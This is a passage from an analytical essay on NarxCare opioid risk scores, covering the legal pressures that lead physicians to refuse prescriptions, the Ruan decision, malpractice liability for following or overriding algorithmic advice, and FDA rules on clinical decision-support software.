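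WIRED's *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021) blurs the distinction between consulting the database and following its scores. It warns that physicians ignore the scores "at their peril", then explains that most states require them to consult the database or risk their licenses. That penalty is for failing to consult the database, so a physician who checks it, sees a score of 900 and prescribes anyway has still met the requirement.

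### How advice comes to work as a command

Physicians face legal and professional risk because other people judge their prescribing decisions, and do so from a one-sided record. When a pharmacy dispenses an opioid, the monitoring database records the prescription under the physician's name. It does not record a refusal to prescribe, or the pain of a patient who goes home without the drug.

Licensing boards get some of their information from this lopsided record. In Arkansas, if the data appear to show misuse or abuse, the health department sends quarterly reports to everyone who prescribed or dispensed the drugs. If the problem seems to continue after 12 months, the department reports those prescribers and dispensers to their licensing boards. A physician who gets the first quarterly report could review the patient's treatment and keep prescribing, but ending the prescriptions is the surest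 way to avoid further reports. Maryland's monitoring program must give a licensing board data for an existing investigation if the board sends a valid subpoena. According to PDMP TTAC's *2020 PDMP Legislative Summary* (2021), the program may also disclose data about a possible breach of professional standards.

In its Death Certificate Project, California's medical board took the death certificates of people who had died of overdoses involving prescribed opioids, used the state's prescription database to find out who had prescribed to them, and opened investigations into hundreds of physicians. Some of the deaths were several years old by then. This is an obvious way to look for dangerous prescribers, but it will also turn up careful ones, because a physician with many very ill patients is more likely to have one who dies.

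Police and prosecutors use the data too. Route Fifty's *In opioid epidemic, states intensify prescription drug monitoring* (2018) reported that a growing number of states were sending unsolicited alerts to doctors, pharmacists and law enforcement about patients on dangerously high doses. According to WIRED, police in some states can search the records without a warrant. The Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs* reports that the databases have shortened investigations into diverted drugs but may also limit legitimate access to medication.

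A Narx Score can add to the legal and professional pressure on a physician even if nobody sends it to the police. A high opioid dose raises the narcotic score and also sets off many of the alerts, so a physician can reasonably read a high score as a sign that other people may be looking at the patient's prescriptions. This possible scrutiny gives the physician a reason to worry, but it isn't evidence about the patient.

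Federal regulations also give pharmacists a "corresponding responsibility" for making sure that a prescription has a legitimate medical purpose, so they can refuse to fill one that they doubt. In Utah, if the database suggests that a patient is getting opioids in amounts or at intervals outside generally recognized standards, then before refusing, the pharmacist must try to reach the prescriber and ask whether the drug is medically justified. This is a sensible safeguard, and a physician who knows the patient can answer the question, but a physician with fifty such patients may get many calls.

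Some employers can see how their physicians' prescribing compares with that of their peers. Route Fifty reported that by 2018 more than half the states had a tool for making this comparison, and that Washington and Wisconsin sent the results to supervisors and medical directors. Bamboo Health's *Why Safe Prescribing Still Falls Short* (2026) markets database checks to health systems partly as a way to comply with their "internal prescribing policies" and prepare for audits. A hospital could write into such a policy a score cut-off that no legislature had considered, and its staff would have to treat it almost like a law.

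Insurers can make a prescription hard to fill even when everyone else agrees to it. In 2019 Medicare had its drug plans block first opioid prescriptions for more than seven days' supply at the pharmacy, unless the patient qualified for an exception. The plans also had to alert pharmacists to consult the prescriber when a patient's total opioid dose reached 90 MME a day. Injured workers may face further limits, which vary by state. *Workers' Compensation Prescription Drug Regulations* (Rothkin, 2026) is a national inventory that includes rules for limiting and monitoring opioid prescriptions.

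A physician who prescribes may have to justify the decision to a pharmacist, then an insurer, then a supervisor, and perhaps years later to a board. Each request is reasonable by itself, but a physician who refuses to prescribe seldom has to justify that to anyone except the patient. Physicians will therefore tend to refuse when a monitoring system's score merely advises caution, even if they think the score is a poor guide.

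### What Ruan requires prosecutors to prove

Prison is the most severe penalty a prescriber can face, and the Supreme Court has made it less likely for those who act in good faith. Federal law makes it a crime to distribute a controlled substance "knowingly or intentionally" except as authorized. A prescription is authorized only if the practitioner issues it for a legitimate medical purpose in the usual course of professional practice. Juries convicted two physicians, Xiulu Ruan and Shakeel Kahn, of prescribing outside those limits, and both challenged the jury instructions on the state of mind required for conviction.

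In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the requirement to act "knowingly or intentionally" applies to the lack of authorization as well as to distributing the drugs. Once a defendant produces some evidence that the prescriptions were authorized, prosecutors must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the physician knowingly or intentionally prescribed without authorization.

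The government had proposed a weaker test, under which a physician would be guilty if they had not made an objectively reasonable, honest effort to prescribe properly. The Court rejected this test because it would make guilt depend on the mental state of a hypothetical "reasonable" doctor rather than the defendant's. It also noted that the regulation on prescriptions is vague, which can make criminal prescribing hard to distinguish from acceptable prescribing. If physicians could go to prison for an honest mistake about what the law allows, they would avoid some legal prescribing too, and patients would lose that treatment.

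If the woman's doctor continues her opioids despite her ORS of 620 because he sincerely believes that she needs them, he does not commit a federal crime under Ruan, even if most of his colleagues would have reduced the dose. But jurors must decide whether he really held that belief, and under the opinion, the more unreasonable it is, the more readily they may conclude that he didn't. A prosecutor could present the score as a warning that he saw and disregarded. His best answer would be a note from the same day explaining why he thought the treatment was right, so a duty to record their reasoning can protect physicians as well as expose them.

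The Court sent both cases back without acquitting either man, and the appeals courts reached different results in 2023. The Eleventh Circuit overturned Ruan's convictions for unlawful distribution but upheld others, including those for conspiracy, while the Tenth Circuit overturned Kahn's convictions and allowed a new trial. In 2024 the Fourth Circuit also ordered a new trial in *United States v. Smithers*. But courts have not used the standard to excuse physicians who plainly knew what they were doing. In *United States v. Heaton* (2023), the Eleventh Circuit upheld a physician's convictions despite incorrect jury instructions, because the evidence of what he knew was so strong that the error made no difference.

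Ruan also applies only to this kind of prosecution. A licensing board can discipline a physician for careless prescribing without proving that the physician knew it was improper, and the decision does not limit employers, pharmacists or insurers.

### The guideline that became a limit

A dose threshold has already had effects similar to those physicians fear from scores. In 2016 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a guideline for primary care that advised clinicians to avoid raising a patient's opioid dose to 90 morphine milligram equivalents (MME) a day or more, or to justify the decision carefully. Although this advice left room for exceptions, insurers, pharmacy chains and some states turned the guideline's figures into limits, and some physicians cut long-term patients down to 90 MME whether or not they were doing well.

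The CDC's 2022 revision of its opioid guideline removed the dose threshold from its formal recommendations. It describes the recommendations as voluntary and says that insurers, health systems and governments should not apply them as inflexible standards or absolute dose limits. It still advises caution at higher doses and recommends checking the monitoring database. But it warns against abruptly stopping opioids in patients who have taken them for a long time, and it says that clinicians should not dismiss patients from their practice because of what the database shows.

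Two years earlier, Kathryn's gynecologist had ended their relationship in a letter that, WIRED reports, cited "a report from the NarxCare database." The CDC's new guideline would have given her a good argument against that decision, but the CDC cannot make a physician keep a patient or repeal the limits that others based on its earlier advice.

A threshold can prompt a review of the patient's care without limiting the dose. Nevada's pocket card uses the same 90 MME as the point for considering a referral to a pain specialist and drawing up a revised treatment plan. This resembles the case reviews that the Veterans Health Administration attached to its risk tool. Bamboo Health also presents its scores as a reason to look more closely. Its disclaimers, much like the CDC's in 2016, are correct, but people who want a simple rule can ignore them.

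### Fear, and patients who cannot find a doctor

Physicians describe themselves as afraid. Sarah Wakeman, an addiction specialist at Massachusetts General Hospital who uses NarxCare, told WIRED that prescribers "have gotten really scared" of being called out. Stefan Kertesz, a professor of medicine in Alabama, said the algorithm leads clinicians to see their sickest patients as their greatest liability. These are informed opinions, but two physicians who speak to journalists about the subject are not a representative sample of prescribers.

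Refusals to prescribe are easier to measure than prescribers' fear. According to the WIRED article, about 43 percent of American clinics won't see new patients who need opioids, which matches the finding of an audit by Lagisetty and colleagues (2021). Callers posing as patients on long-term opioids phoned primary care clinics in nine states. Each clinic got one call from a patient whose previous doctor had supposedly retired and another from a patient whose doctor had supposedly stopped prescribing for an unstated reason. Of the 452 clinics that answered both, 43 percent said their clinicians would not prescribe in either case, 32 percent said they might in both, and the rest gave different answers to the two callers. The clinics that gave different answers were more likely to be willing when the doctor had retired.

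The audit shows how hard it can be for patients to replace a doctor, and that an unexplained break with the last one can count against them. The calls were not about scores, and they don't show that clinics refused out of fear of sanctions. A clinic may refuse because it lacks expertise in chronic pain, because these patients need a lot of time, or because its physicians think long-term opioids are bad medicine. The person who answers the telephone may also be stricter than the physician.

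In *Pain patients caught in the crossfire of US opioid policies, experts say* (Olinger, 2026), doctors and advocates say that government rules still leave some people with chronic pain without the relief they need. *Opioid deprescribing*, a 2025 article, links the use of monitoring databases to strained trust and undertreated pain in some cases.

The Minnesota email trial, *Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Reminder Emails, Program Use, and Prescribing*, suggests that legal pressure is more effective at getting clinicians to search the database than at changing what they prescribe.

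### The case for the pressure

Legislatures had good reasons to stop relying on physicians' discretion. *Fighting abuse with prescription tracking* reports that opioid prescriptions in the United States rose from 76 million in 1991 to 250 million in 2010, helped by aggressive marketing and medical boards' relaxed rules. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs* (2016) reports that about 19,000 people died of overdoses involving prescription opioids in 2014, 16 percent more than in 2013.

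Some physicians were dangerous. In 2015 a Los Angeles jury convicted Hsiu-Ying Tseng of second-degree murder over the deaths of three patients. She had kept prescribing after learning that other patients of hers had died. Neither colleagues' good judgement nor a polite reminder protects the patients of a doctor like this, so somebody has to be able to find such a doctor in the prescription data and take away the license.

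Careful physicians can also do harm if they don't check the prescription monitoring database. Suppose two doctors, unaware of each other, each prescribe a patient 45 MME of oxycodone a day. Each thinks the dose is moderate, but the patient is taking 90 MME a day, and if a third doctor has prescribed a benzodiazepine, the combination could stop the patient's breathing. None of the three has made a mistake about anything in their own charts. A database search takes a few minutes and would show all these prescriptions, so a physician who skips it to save time is risking the patient's life.

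The number of deaths caused by missed searches is much harder to prove, because that requires knowing what the physician would have done after seeing the record. Comparisons between states have produced mixed results. Pew found that mandates covering all prescribers and all first opioid prescriptions were associated with fewer opioid prescriptions. But *Prescription drug monitoring programs and perioperative opioid prescribing and adverse events*, which covered 597,455 operations on Medicare patients aged 65 and over, found no change in prescribing or harm after states introduced mandates. Presumably, few of these surgical patients were doctor shoppers, so mandatory searches had fewer cases to detect.

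The evidence on overdose deaths is also mixed. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in the Effects of Prescription Drug Monitoring Program*, a 2025 article, reviews some studies in which deaths from prescription opioids fell after a mandate, others in which opioid deaths rose, and one in which heroin and cocaine deaths rose while prescription drug deaths fell.

These points support a duty to check the monitoring record much more strongly than they support pressure to refuse prescriptions. The patient with two oxycodone prescriptions is in danger because nobody has opened the record. A physician who opens it can call the other doctor, agree on a single prescriber and offer naloxone. Abruptly stopping both prescriptions would expose the patient to the dangers of withdrawal.

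The authorities already accept that enforcement can endanger patients. When federal agents are about to act against a prescriber, the Opioid Rapid Response Program notifies state health agencies so that they can help the patients who will lose their doctor. As of 2024, 33 monitoring programs were working with its teams, according to PDMP TTAC. The program also covers practices that close because a doctor retires or dies. It probably would not reach the patients of a frightened physician who keeps the office open but stops prescribing, because nobody would notify the agency.

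## Who is responsible when a score misleads

Suppose a man with chronic back pain gets oxycodone from a clinic whose doctors work in rotation. The clinic prescribes ten days' supply at a time, so six doctors have signed his prescriptions in the past two months. He collects each refill a few days early, always from the same pharmacy. One Friday afternoon, he has a day's tablets left and the clinic is closed for a long weekend, so he asks a hospital physician for enough to last until Tuesday. She sees a narcotic Narx Score of 571, tells him the score is too high and refuses. By Sunday he is dizzy and vomiting from withdrawal, and he falls and breaks his hip.

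Every entry in his record is correct, and the software has calculated his score as designed. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Fact Sheet* (2023) describes the Narx Scores as separating low from high exposure by "multiple prescribers, pharmacies and overlaps", and the clinic's rota produces both the prescribers and the overlaps. The weights in the company's manual give a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose the man has the same average values as the patient in the manual's worked example for prescribers (77), opioid dose (84) and overlapping days (57), and a value of 10 for his single pharmacy:

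(77 + 10 + 3 × 84 + 2 × 57) ÷ 8 ≈ 57

With one active prescription, that makes 571. If the software treated the clinic as one prescriber, also with a value of 10, the overlaps would disappear, because only overlaps between different prescribers count:

(10 + 10 + 3 × 84 + 0) ÷ 8 = 34

The same tablets at the same dose would then produce a score of 341. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare® and Patients* tells patients that a stable dose from a limited number of prescribers and pharmacies should produce a score in the lower half of the range, even if the dose is extremely high, but this does not help a patient who sees a different doctor at every visit.

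### Who knew, and who could have changed it

| | Knew or could easily have learned | Could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | That all six prescribers shared an address | Her decision |
| Hospital | That staff saw the score before the record | The display, the time allowed and any cut-off rule |
| State program | Which inputs raise a score | Whether to buy the scores, and on what terms |
| Bamboo Health | That rotating staff can raise a score | The formula and the display |

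The physician had the simplest remedy. NarxCare's prescription table gives each prescriber's name and address, so a minute's reading would have explained most of the score. *Explain these Narx Scores*, a guidance sheet on the Michigan program's website, refers clinicians with questions about a prescription to the pharmacy or the prescriber. The clinic was closed, but she could have called the pharmacy. She could also have prescribed four days of tablets, which would have been a small commitment.

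The hospital had been warned about risk scores. KFF Health News reported that the CDC cautioned that these scores may come from "proprietary algorithms that are not publicly available" and could be biased. A hospital makes this kind of mistake more likely when it puts the score in the patient's header and the prescriptions two clicks away.

The state program could do little for this man because it corrects errors in data, and his data are accurate. Its influence comes earlier, when it decides whether to pay for scores.

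Bamboo Health knew most about the problem, since it warns in its own manual that a clinic with rotating staff may explain a high score. Counting prescribers by practice would have helped this man, but it would also have counted several reckless doctors at one practice, or all the doctors at a large hospital, as a single prescriber. The company could reasonably keep its formula and show on the display that the prescribers share an address.

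### "I could not check"

If the physician had been looking at an ORS instead, she could truthfully say that she had no way of checking it. Van den Hoven's argument about epistemic enslavement would not excuse her, because he also holds people to what he calls meta-task responsibility. Rooksby explains that this idea extends Robert Goodin's account of how members of a group share duties. A task responsibility is a duty to bring something about, such as relief of the man's pain, and a negative task responsibility is a duty to do no harm in the process. Van den Hoven adds a duty to ensure that conditions make it possible to fulfil both.

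This makes what the physician did before Friday afternoon relevant. She may have worked with the scores for two years. In that time she could have found out what the ORS measures, asked whether anyone had tested it on local patients, or complained that she had to decide too quickly. If she did none of these things, she is partly responsible for being unable to check the score on Friday, and that inability is at best a partial excuse. If she complained and the hospital ignored her, her excuse is much better.

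In the case as first described, nobody needs this argument, because she could have checked a Narx Score on the spot.

Rooksby accepts the internal responsibilities in van den Hoven's duty, which concern a person's own capacities, but thinks the external ones are far-fetched even for someone acting alone. In Rooksby's example, a man who has to feed his dog has an internal responsibility to keep Saturday free and know which bus goes to the butcher. Making sure that the butcher has the meat is an external responsibility. In an organization, external responsibilities would require each employee to make sure that the equipment works and that every colleague she relies on is doing the job properly.

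Rooksby has two objections to imposing that on individuals. One, the Demandingness Problem, is that ordinary users cannot find errors that experts miss. Even a system's designers cannot guarantee that it has no bugs. An employee who hired an expert to inspect the system could not judge the expert's report, and it is unclear what a separate inspection for each employee would add to periodic inspections commissioned by the organization.

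The Source of the Error Problem is that users cannot tell where an error came from, because information systems pass on what people enter as well as what computers generate. If a patient's score looks wrong, a physician may not know whether the error came from the pharmacy, the linking of records or the formula. Rooksby is especially concerned about junior staff, who would become responsible for catching their superiors' errors and even deliberate falsehoods. A nurse practitioner under a hospital rule that forbids opioids above a certain score would have to check the work of the committee that wrote the rule.

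Both objections apply well to the ORS. Physicians could hardly have discovered from their work on the ward that its published precision came from a sample in which half the people had died. The objections don't excuse the physician who refused the man with the Narx Score of 571, because learning that the score counts prescribers is an internal responsibility and takes no expertise.

### The organization first

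Rooksby proposes instead that the duty falls first on the group as a whole, which then assigns it to particular people in a way that aims for good outcomes and fairness. The group might appoint monitors or commission an independent assessment. Anyone given supervisory duties should get extra time for them, and staff should get more training in using the system. Rooksby also points out that most employees are not under pressure all day. They can use the quieter hours to notice and report oddities, and organizations could provide internal ombudsmen or anonymous complaints centers to receive the reports.

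At the man's hospital, someone would have the job of reviewing the prescriptions behind twenty refusals a month. The reviewer would probably notice the clinic within weeks, but no single physician would, because each sees only a few of the clinic's patients.

Rooksby admits that this arrangement may leave no obvious person to answer for a disaster. It also fits a group of equals with a shared task better than it fits NarxCare. The hospital, the state and the company have no common management, and the hospital cannot order Bamboo Health to change a formula that the state has bought. "The organization first" therefore determines who should review refusals, but not who should fix the score.

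Pozzi and van den Hoven fill some of that gap by giving designers a second-order responsibility to create a workplace in which physicians can keep their autonomy and responsibility. Doctors share this duty "individually and collectively", and must monitor whether their working conditions allow them to do what they ought to. The word "collectively" brings Pozzi and van den Hoven closer to Rooksby's position, though in the commentary they do not discuss Rooksby's objections or say how the duty is divided.

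A sensible rule would be to divide responsibility according to who can act. Only Bamboo Health can change how the software counts prescribers, so it has the main duty to deal with a flaw it has described in its manual. But "designer" should also include whoever at the hospital decided where the score appears on the screen.

Mishra argues in the thesis *Black-box AI in Medicine* that clinicians can use a model accountably without an explanation of its reasoning. If so, a hospital could answer for its use of the ORS by testing how the score performs on its own patients, and Bamboo Health's secrecy about the coefficients would not excuse skipping the test.

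### Meaningful human control

A physician signs every prescription, so NarxCare always has a human in the loop. Philosophers who write about "meaningful human control" think this is not enough. The version that Pozzi and Santoni de Sio apply to medicine comes from a 2018 paper by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who adapted a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. It has two conditions:

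- Tracking: the system's behavior must respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and change when those reasons change.
- Tracing: at least one person involved must understand what the technology can really do and also recognize his or her own moral responsibility for what it does.

"System" here means the software, its users and the rules they work under. The man's reason for having six prescribers could not affect his score, but the physician could have asked him about it, and his answer could have changed the outcome. Tracking therefore failed on Friday because of how she used the score, and it might have succeeded if a different physician had used the same software.

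Tracing also looks doubtful, although Pozzi and Santoni de Sio leave it aside. Bamboo Health's analysts understand the formula but never meet the patients. The physician knows she is responsible for the patient, but may not know what the score measures. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio do insist that tracing responsibility to a lawmaker or some other distant figure isn't enough, because physicians themselves need to be in control.

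They add that patients also need control, and can lose it. After doctors have disbelieved a patient several times, he may lose confidence in his ability to explain himself, and so contribute less at the next visit. Inviting him to participate won't help much if nobody acts on what he says.

The theory is less helpful when reasons conflict. A patient's wish for tablets, a physician's fear of a board and a hospital's wish to save money are all reasons, and somebody has to decide which are "relevant". Pozzi and Santoni de Sio say this depends on the context and warn against confusing relevant reasons with dominant ones. That is good advice, but the physician still doesn't know how much weight to give the man's account.

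They also claim that the law discourages physicians from taking responsibility, because a clinician who simply follows the system is "on the safe side". Whether that is true in a civil lawsuit is partly an empirical question.

### What "sole justification" does

Bamboo Health states in its standard disclaimer that nobody should use NarxCare information as the "sole justification" for providing or refusing medication, and in its FAQ that the decision "remains with the provider". On its page for patients, the company tells those refused medication because of a score that its training materials "very specifically advise" against using scores this way, and tells them to take the matter up with whoever refused.

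The disclaimer gives physicians some protection. If the hospital had a rule against prescribing opioids to patients who score above 500, the physician could point out that the vendor forbids using the score that way. But the man's lawyer could make the same point about her refusal.

But the word "sole" makes the condition easy to meet. Hardly anyone refuses for only one reason, and the physician could say that she had never met the man before, that it was Friday afternoon, or that he seemed anxious. A stricter instruction would require physicians to open the prescription record before making any decision that a score has influenced.

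The disclaimer also leaves the physician with the blame whichever way she decides. Under its terms, she misused the product if she refuses because of the score and the man is hurt, and the decision was still hers if she prescribes despite the score and he overdoses. Yet the company has sold NarxCare as a way to influence such decisions. The 2019 product sheet offered "objective insights" into possible misuse, and Bamboo Health's *Product Overview NarxCare* (2022) promises "more confident prescribing decisions" on the same page as the disclaimer.

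So the disclaimer both protects the physician's judgement and shifts blame to her. The shift is fair where she can do what the company expects, which is to exercise independent judgement about the score. She can do this for a Narx Score because the prescriptions are on the page. But the company withholds the formula for an ORS, so it should keep more of the blame when that number is wrong.

### Malpractice and the standard of care

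To win a malpractice suit, the man would have to prove that the physician owed him a duty of care, that she breached it, and that the breach caused his injury. Whether she breached it depends on the standard of care. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that courts used to tie this standard closely to customary practice, but now tend to ask what a competent physician would do in the circumstances. American juries usually decide after hearing experts hired by each side. The man's expert would cite the CDC's warnings and the vendor's disclaimer. The physician's expert might say that many careful hospital physicians decline to refill another clinic's opioids, regardless of the score.

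Sánchez notes that a clinician may be liable for following an incorrect recommendation or for disregarding a correct one. All ten physicians interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), a study of AI systems that explain their output, worried that relying on AI without critical thought could amount to negligence. One said of prescribing, "it's still 100% on me." Another feared the legal consequences of documenting whether they had accepted or rejected the AI's advice. Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a study about psychiatry, were wary of the legal risk when their assessment disagreed with an AI recommendation.

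Since few such cases reach a verdict, researchers have turned to mock jurors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues with more than 1,300 members of the public. In one of its two cases, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain:

| What the mock jurors read | Share siding with the patient |
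|---|---|
| No AI involved | just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often it wrongly clears a scan | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

Juror support for the radiologist fell by nearly 20 percentage points when the radiologist disagreed with a correct AI and rose by about six when the radiologist agreed with a wrong one. On these figures, following the system reduces the radiologist's legal risk but doesn't remove it, since half the jurors still sided with the patient. That supports a weaker version of Pozzi and Santoni de Sio's claim.

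The comparison with opioid prescribing is loose, because a scan either shows a bleed or doesn't, while a Narx Score doesn't detect anything. Still, if a physician prescribes opioids despite a high score and the patient dies, that physician resembles the radiologist who overruled the AI. The physician who refused the man resembles the radiologist who went along with the AI's mistake.

Her overall exposure also depends on how often each choice leads to harm. Suppose that 3 of every 100 flagged patients would come to serious harm if they received opioids, that all of them sued, and that 75 percent won. She would lose 2.25 cases. If patients harmed by a refusal won 50 percent of the time, 4.5 of every 100 would have to come to harm and sue for refusing to be equally risky. Untreated pain at home is much harder to prove in court than a death, so physicians probably have even less to fear from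 refusing than this calculation implies.

Error rates could help defend a physician who overrides a high ORS, because jurors who hear how few flagged patients die may be less inclined to treat the score as a warning that she ignored. They may be more inclined to do so if they hear only the company's precision figure of 75 percent.

Whether a physician forms a judgment before seeing the AI's output also matters. In March 2026, Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reported a follow-up experiment with 282 people in which the AI correctly flagged a bleed and the radiologist overruled it. Nearly 75 percent of mock jurors found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI's flag, compared with 53 percent when the radiologist had read it both before and after. A physician who writes down a provisional plan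 before looking at the score, then reviews the plan afterwards, might also be blamed less and would have some protection against anchoring.

Tacconelli and colleagues found smaller effects. In their story, a hospital's AI recommends a standard or nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, the physician accepts or rejects the advice, and the patient is always harmed. In 2023, 1,202 American adults rated how reasonable the decision was, from 1 to 7:

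| | Physician accepts | Physician rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommends standard care | 5.45 | 4.74 |
| AI recommends nonstandard care | 5.16 | 5.03 |

Participants judged physicians most harshly for rejecting advice to give standard care. When the advice was to give nonstandard care, their judgments of accepting and rejecting it were statistically equivalent. The pattern was broadly similar among 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The researchers included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts.

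How these results apply to the man whose score was 571 depends on what counts as standard care. The CDC advises against abruptly stopping long-term opioids, so if jurors took the score as advice to refuse, following it would arguably have meant departing from standard care. Going by these results, doing so would neither have protected the physician nor made things much worse for her. The average rating for every decision was above the midpoint of the scale, so the typical participant thought each decision defensible even though the patient had been harmed.

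Sánchez relays advice from Sokol, who writes on professional ethics, that clinicians should record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation and give a reason other than that the system produced it. "Six prescribers, all at one clinic, confirmed with the pharmacy" would be an adequate reason, but "Narx Score 571" would not. Sokol also reported in September 2026 that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

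### Dividing the damages

A jury might find more than one party at fault. Suppose the man's losses come to $100,000, and the jury assigns 50 percent of the fault to the physician, 20 percent each to the hospital and Bamboo Health, and 10 percent to him for leaving his refill so late. (The state may be immune from suit.) What he receives depends on where he lives. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, set out the main rules:

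- Under comparative negligence he loses only his own 10 percent and can recover $90,000. Under contributory negligence he gets nothing, because he was partly at fault.
- Under proportionate liability the physician owes $50,000 and the others $20,000 each. Under joint and several liability he can collect the whole $90,000 from any one of them.

Many states use compromises between these rules, and a hospital usually has to answer for the negligence of its employees anyway.

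The percentages of fault may be distorted if jurors blame the software, which cannot pay. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 mock jurors to divide fault in stories about harm from generative AI, none of them about malpractice. At first, 36 percent assigned some fault to the AI itself. When they learned that it could not legally bear any, they moved that blame to the AI's user or the victim, rather than to the company that deployed it, in 27 to 73 percent of cases, depending on how the researchers counted.

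The researchers connect this to what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator takes excessive blame for a machine's failure. If that happened in the man's lawsuit, the physician or the man himself would be blamed for the formula's failure. As a remedy, Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. A similar rule for risk scores would make it easier for the man to recover full damages, but it could also leave a careless physician paying the vendor's share.

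Colorado's 2026 AI law divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. It applies only to claims under the state's antidiscrimination law over decisions materially influenced by covered automated technology, so it would not cover an ordinary malpractice claim.

No court appears to have published a ruling on a refusal based on a NarxCare score. The nearest case is a proposed class action that accused Walgreens of disability discrimination for discouraging its pharmacists from filling high-dose opioid prescriptions. A federal judge in San Francisco dismissed it, according to KFF Health News' *Judge Dismisses Opioid Discrimination Lawsuit Against Walgreens*. The dispute was about the pharmacy's policy on doses, not scores.

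The scores may have harmed patients despite the lack of rulings. Most malpractice disputes end in private settlements, and patients cannot open NarxCare to see what their physician saw. The man with the broken hip knows there was a score because his physician told him, but if she had just said no, he might never have thought to ask.

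## Independent review: regulation and design

Many medical devices need clearance or approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before a company can sell them, and software can count as a device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted several kinds of software. One exemption covers software that helps clinicians make decisions, but only if they can review the basis of its recommendations for themselves (section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act). Roughly, software that leaves clinicians epistemically dependent stays under regulation.

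### The four criteria

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads the exemption. Software must meet all four criteria:

1. It does not process medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory tests or sensors.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
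4. The company intends it to let the professional "independently review the basis" of those recommendations, and so not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

Criterion 4 concerns what the company intends. A hospital that forbids opioids above a Narx Score of 500 makes its staff rely on the score, but presumably this doesn't change the software's legal status. Bamboo Health can also point to its disclaimers as evidence that it doesn't intend such reliance.

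After notice and public comment, the health secretary can bring exempt software back under regulation if the secretary finds that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### The 2022 guidance and its revision

The FDA's guidance isn't binding, but it shows companies what to expect. In 2022 the agency interpreted criterion 3 strictly. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) quotes its statement that software fails the criterion if it gives a "risk probability or risk score" for a specific disease or condition. The ORS would probably have failed, since it scores the risk of overdose. There was a stronger argument that the Narx Scores met the criterion because they summarize past prescriptions, although the company had once marketed them as signs of risk.

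Senator Bill Cassidy criticized the 2022 guidance, saying the FDA was expanding its authority without identifying safety problems that justified it (Awesome Capital, *Hidden Formulas, High Stakes*, 2025, a repost of a Medscape Medical News article). The FDA's list of medical device petitions, *CDRH Petitions*, includes two from 2023 that asked the agency to withdraw the guidance. One came from a coalition interested in decision-support software, and the other argued that the guidance violated the First Amendment by regulating physicians' professional speech. The FDA answered both in January 2025 and kept the guidance for another year.

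In January 2026 the FDA replaced its guidance and dropped the sentence about risk scores. It did not say that risk scores meet criterion 3, but it announced "enforcement discretion", meaning that it will not enforce device requirements for some software that is technically a device. This applies where only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of the FDA's examples is a tool that predicts cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA would still regulate the tool if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours.

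Another of the FDA's examples resembles the case of the two patients with an ORS of 620. The agency would not regulate software that recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain, but it would regulate similar software for acute back pain after an injury or in another emergency, when the patient may need treatment at once.

Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes the revision as helpful but not a fundamental deregulatory shift. Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA now reads the exemption more broadly, and they worry about risk scores that nobody has properly validated. They also note that the FDA can withdraw its discretion later. The change is easy to miss. Wang and colleagues still write in a February 2026 paper that risk scores fail criterion 3.

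### NarxCare under the current test

| | Narx Score | ORS |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images or signals | Meets it | Meets it |
| 2. Medical information | Meets it | Probably meets it |
| 3. Supports a recommendation | Probably meets it | Uncertain, but the FDA may choose not to enforce |
| 4. Independent review | Comes close | Doubtful |

Neither score uses images or sensor data. The FDA defines "patterns" as repeated measurements of a signal, such as a heart tracing, not a pattern of pharmacy visits. Prescription records are medical information, but the FDA also expects accepted sources to support the relevance of a tool's inputs. Relevance is easier to show for an opioid dose than for the number of pharmacies a patient uses.

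Bamboo Health told Axios (*FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device*, 2023) that NarxCare is "expressly exempt from FDA regulation" because it makes no clinical recommendations and only helps providers decide. Nabarun Dasgupta, an epidemiologist who has evaluated prescription monitoring programs, told Axios that the company was "splitting hairs". The company's argument is odd because the exemption in section 520(o)(1)(E) covers software that supports or provides recommendations. If NarxCare recommends nothing, it is unclear what clinicians are supposed to review. But the FDA counts information that merely informs or influences a decision as support, so NarxCare may still fit that description.

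Most of the dispute is therefore about criterion 4. The FDA recommends that a company state who should use the software and for which patients, identify the inputs, and explain in plain language how it built and tested the algorithm. The output should also show what is known about the individual patient and what is missing. These recommendations apply to proprietary software too, though companies may find other ways to make independent review possible.

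One of the FDA's model cases is a tool that lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease. It names the practice guidelines the list is based on and shows how the patient's information matches them and whether any expected information was missing. A physician who doubts an option can read the guideline it is based on.

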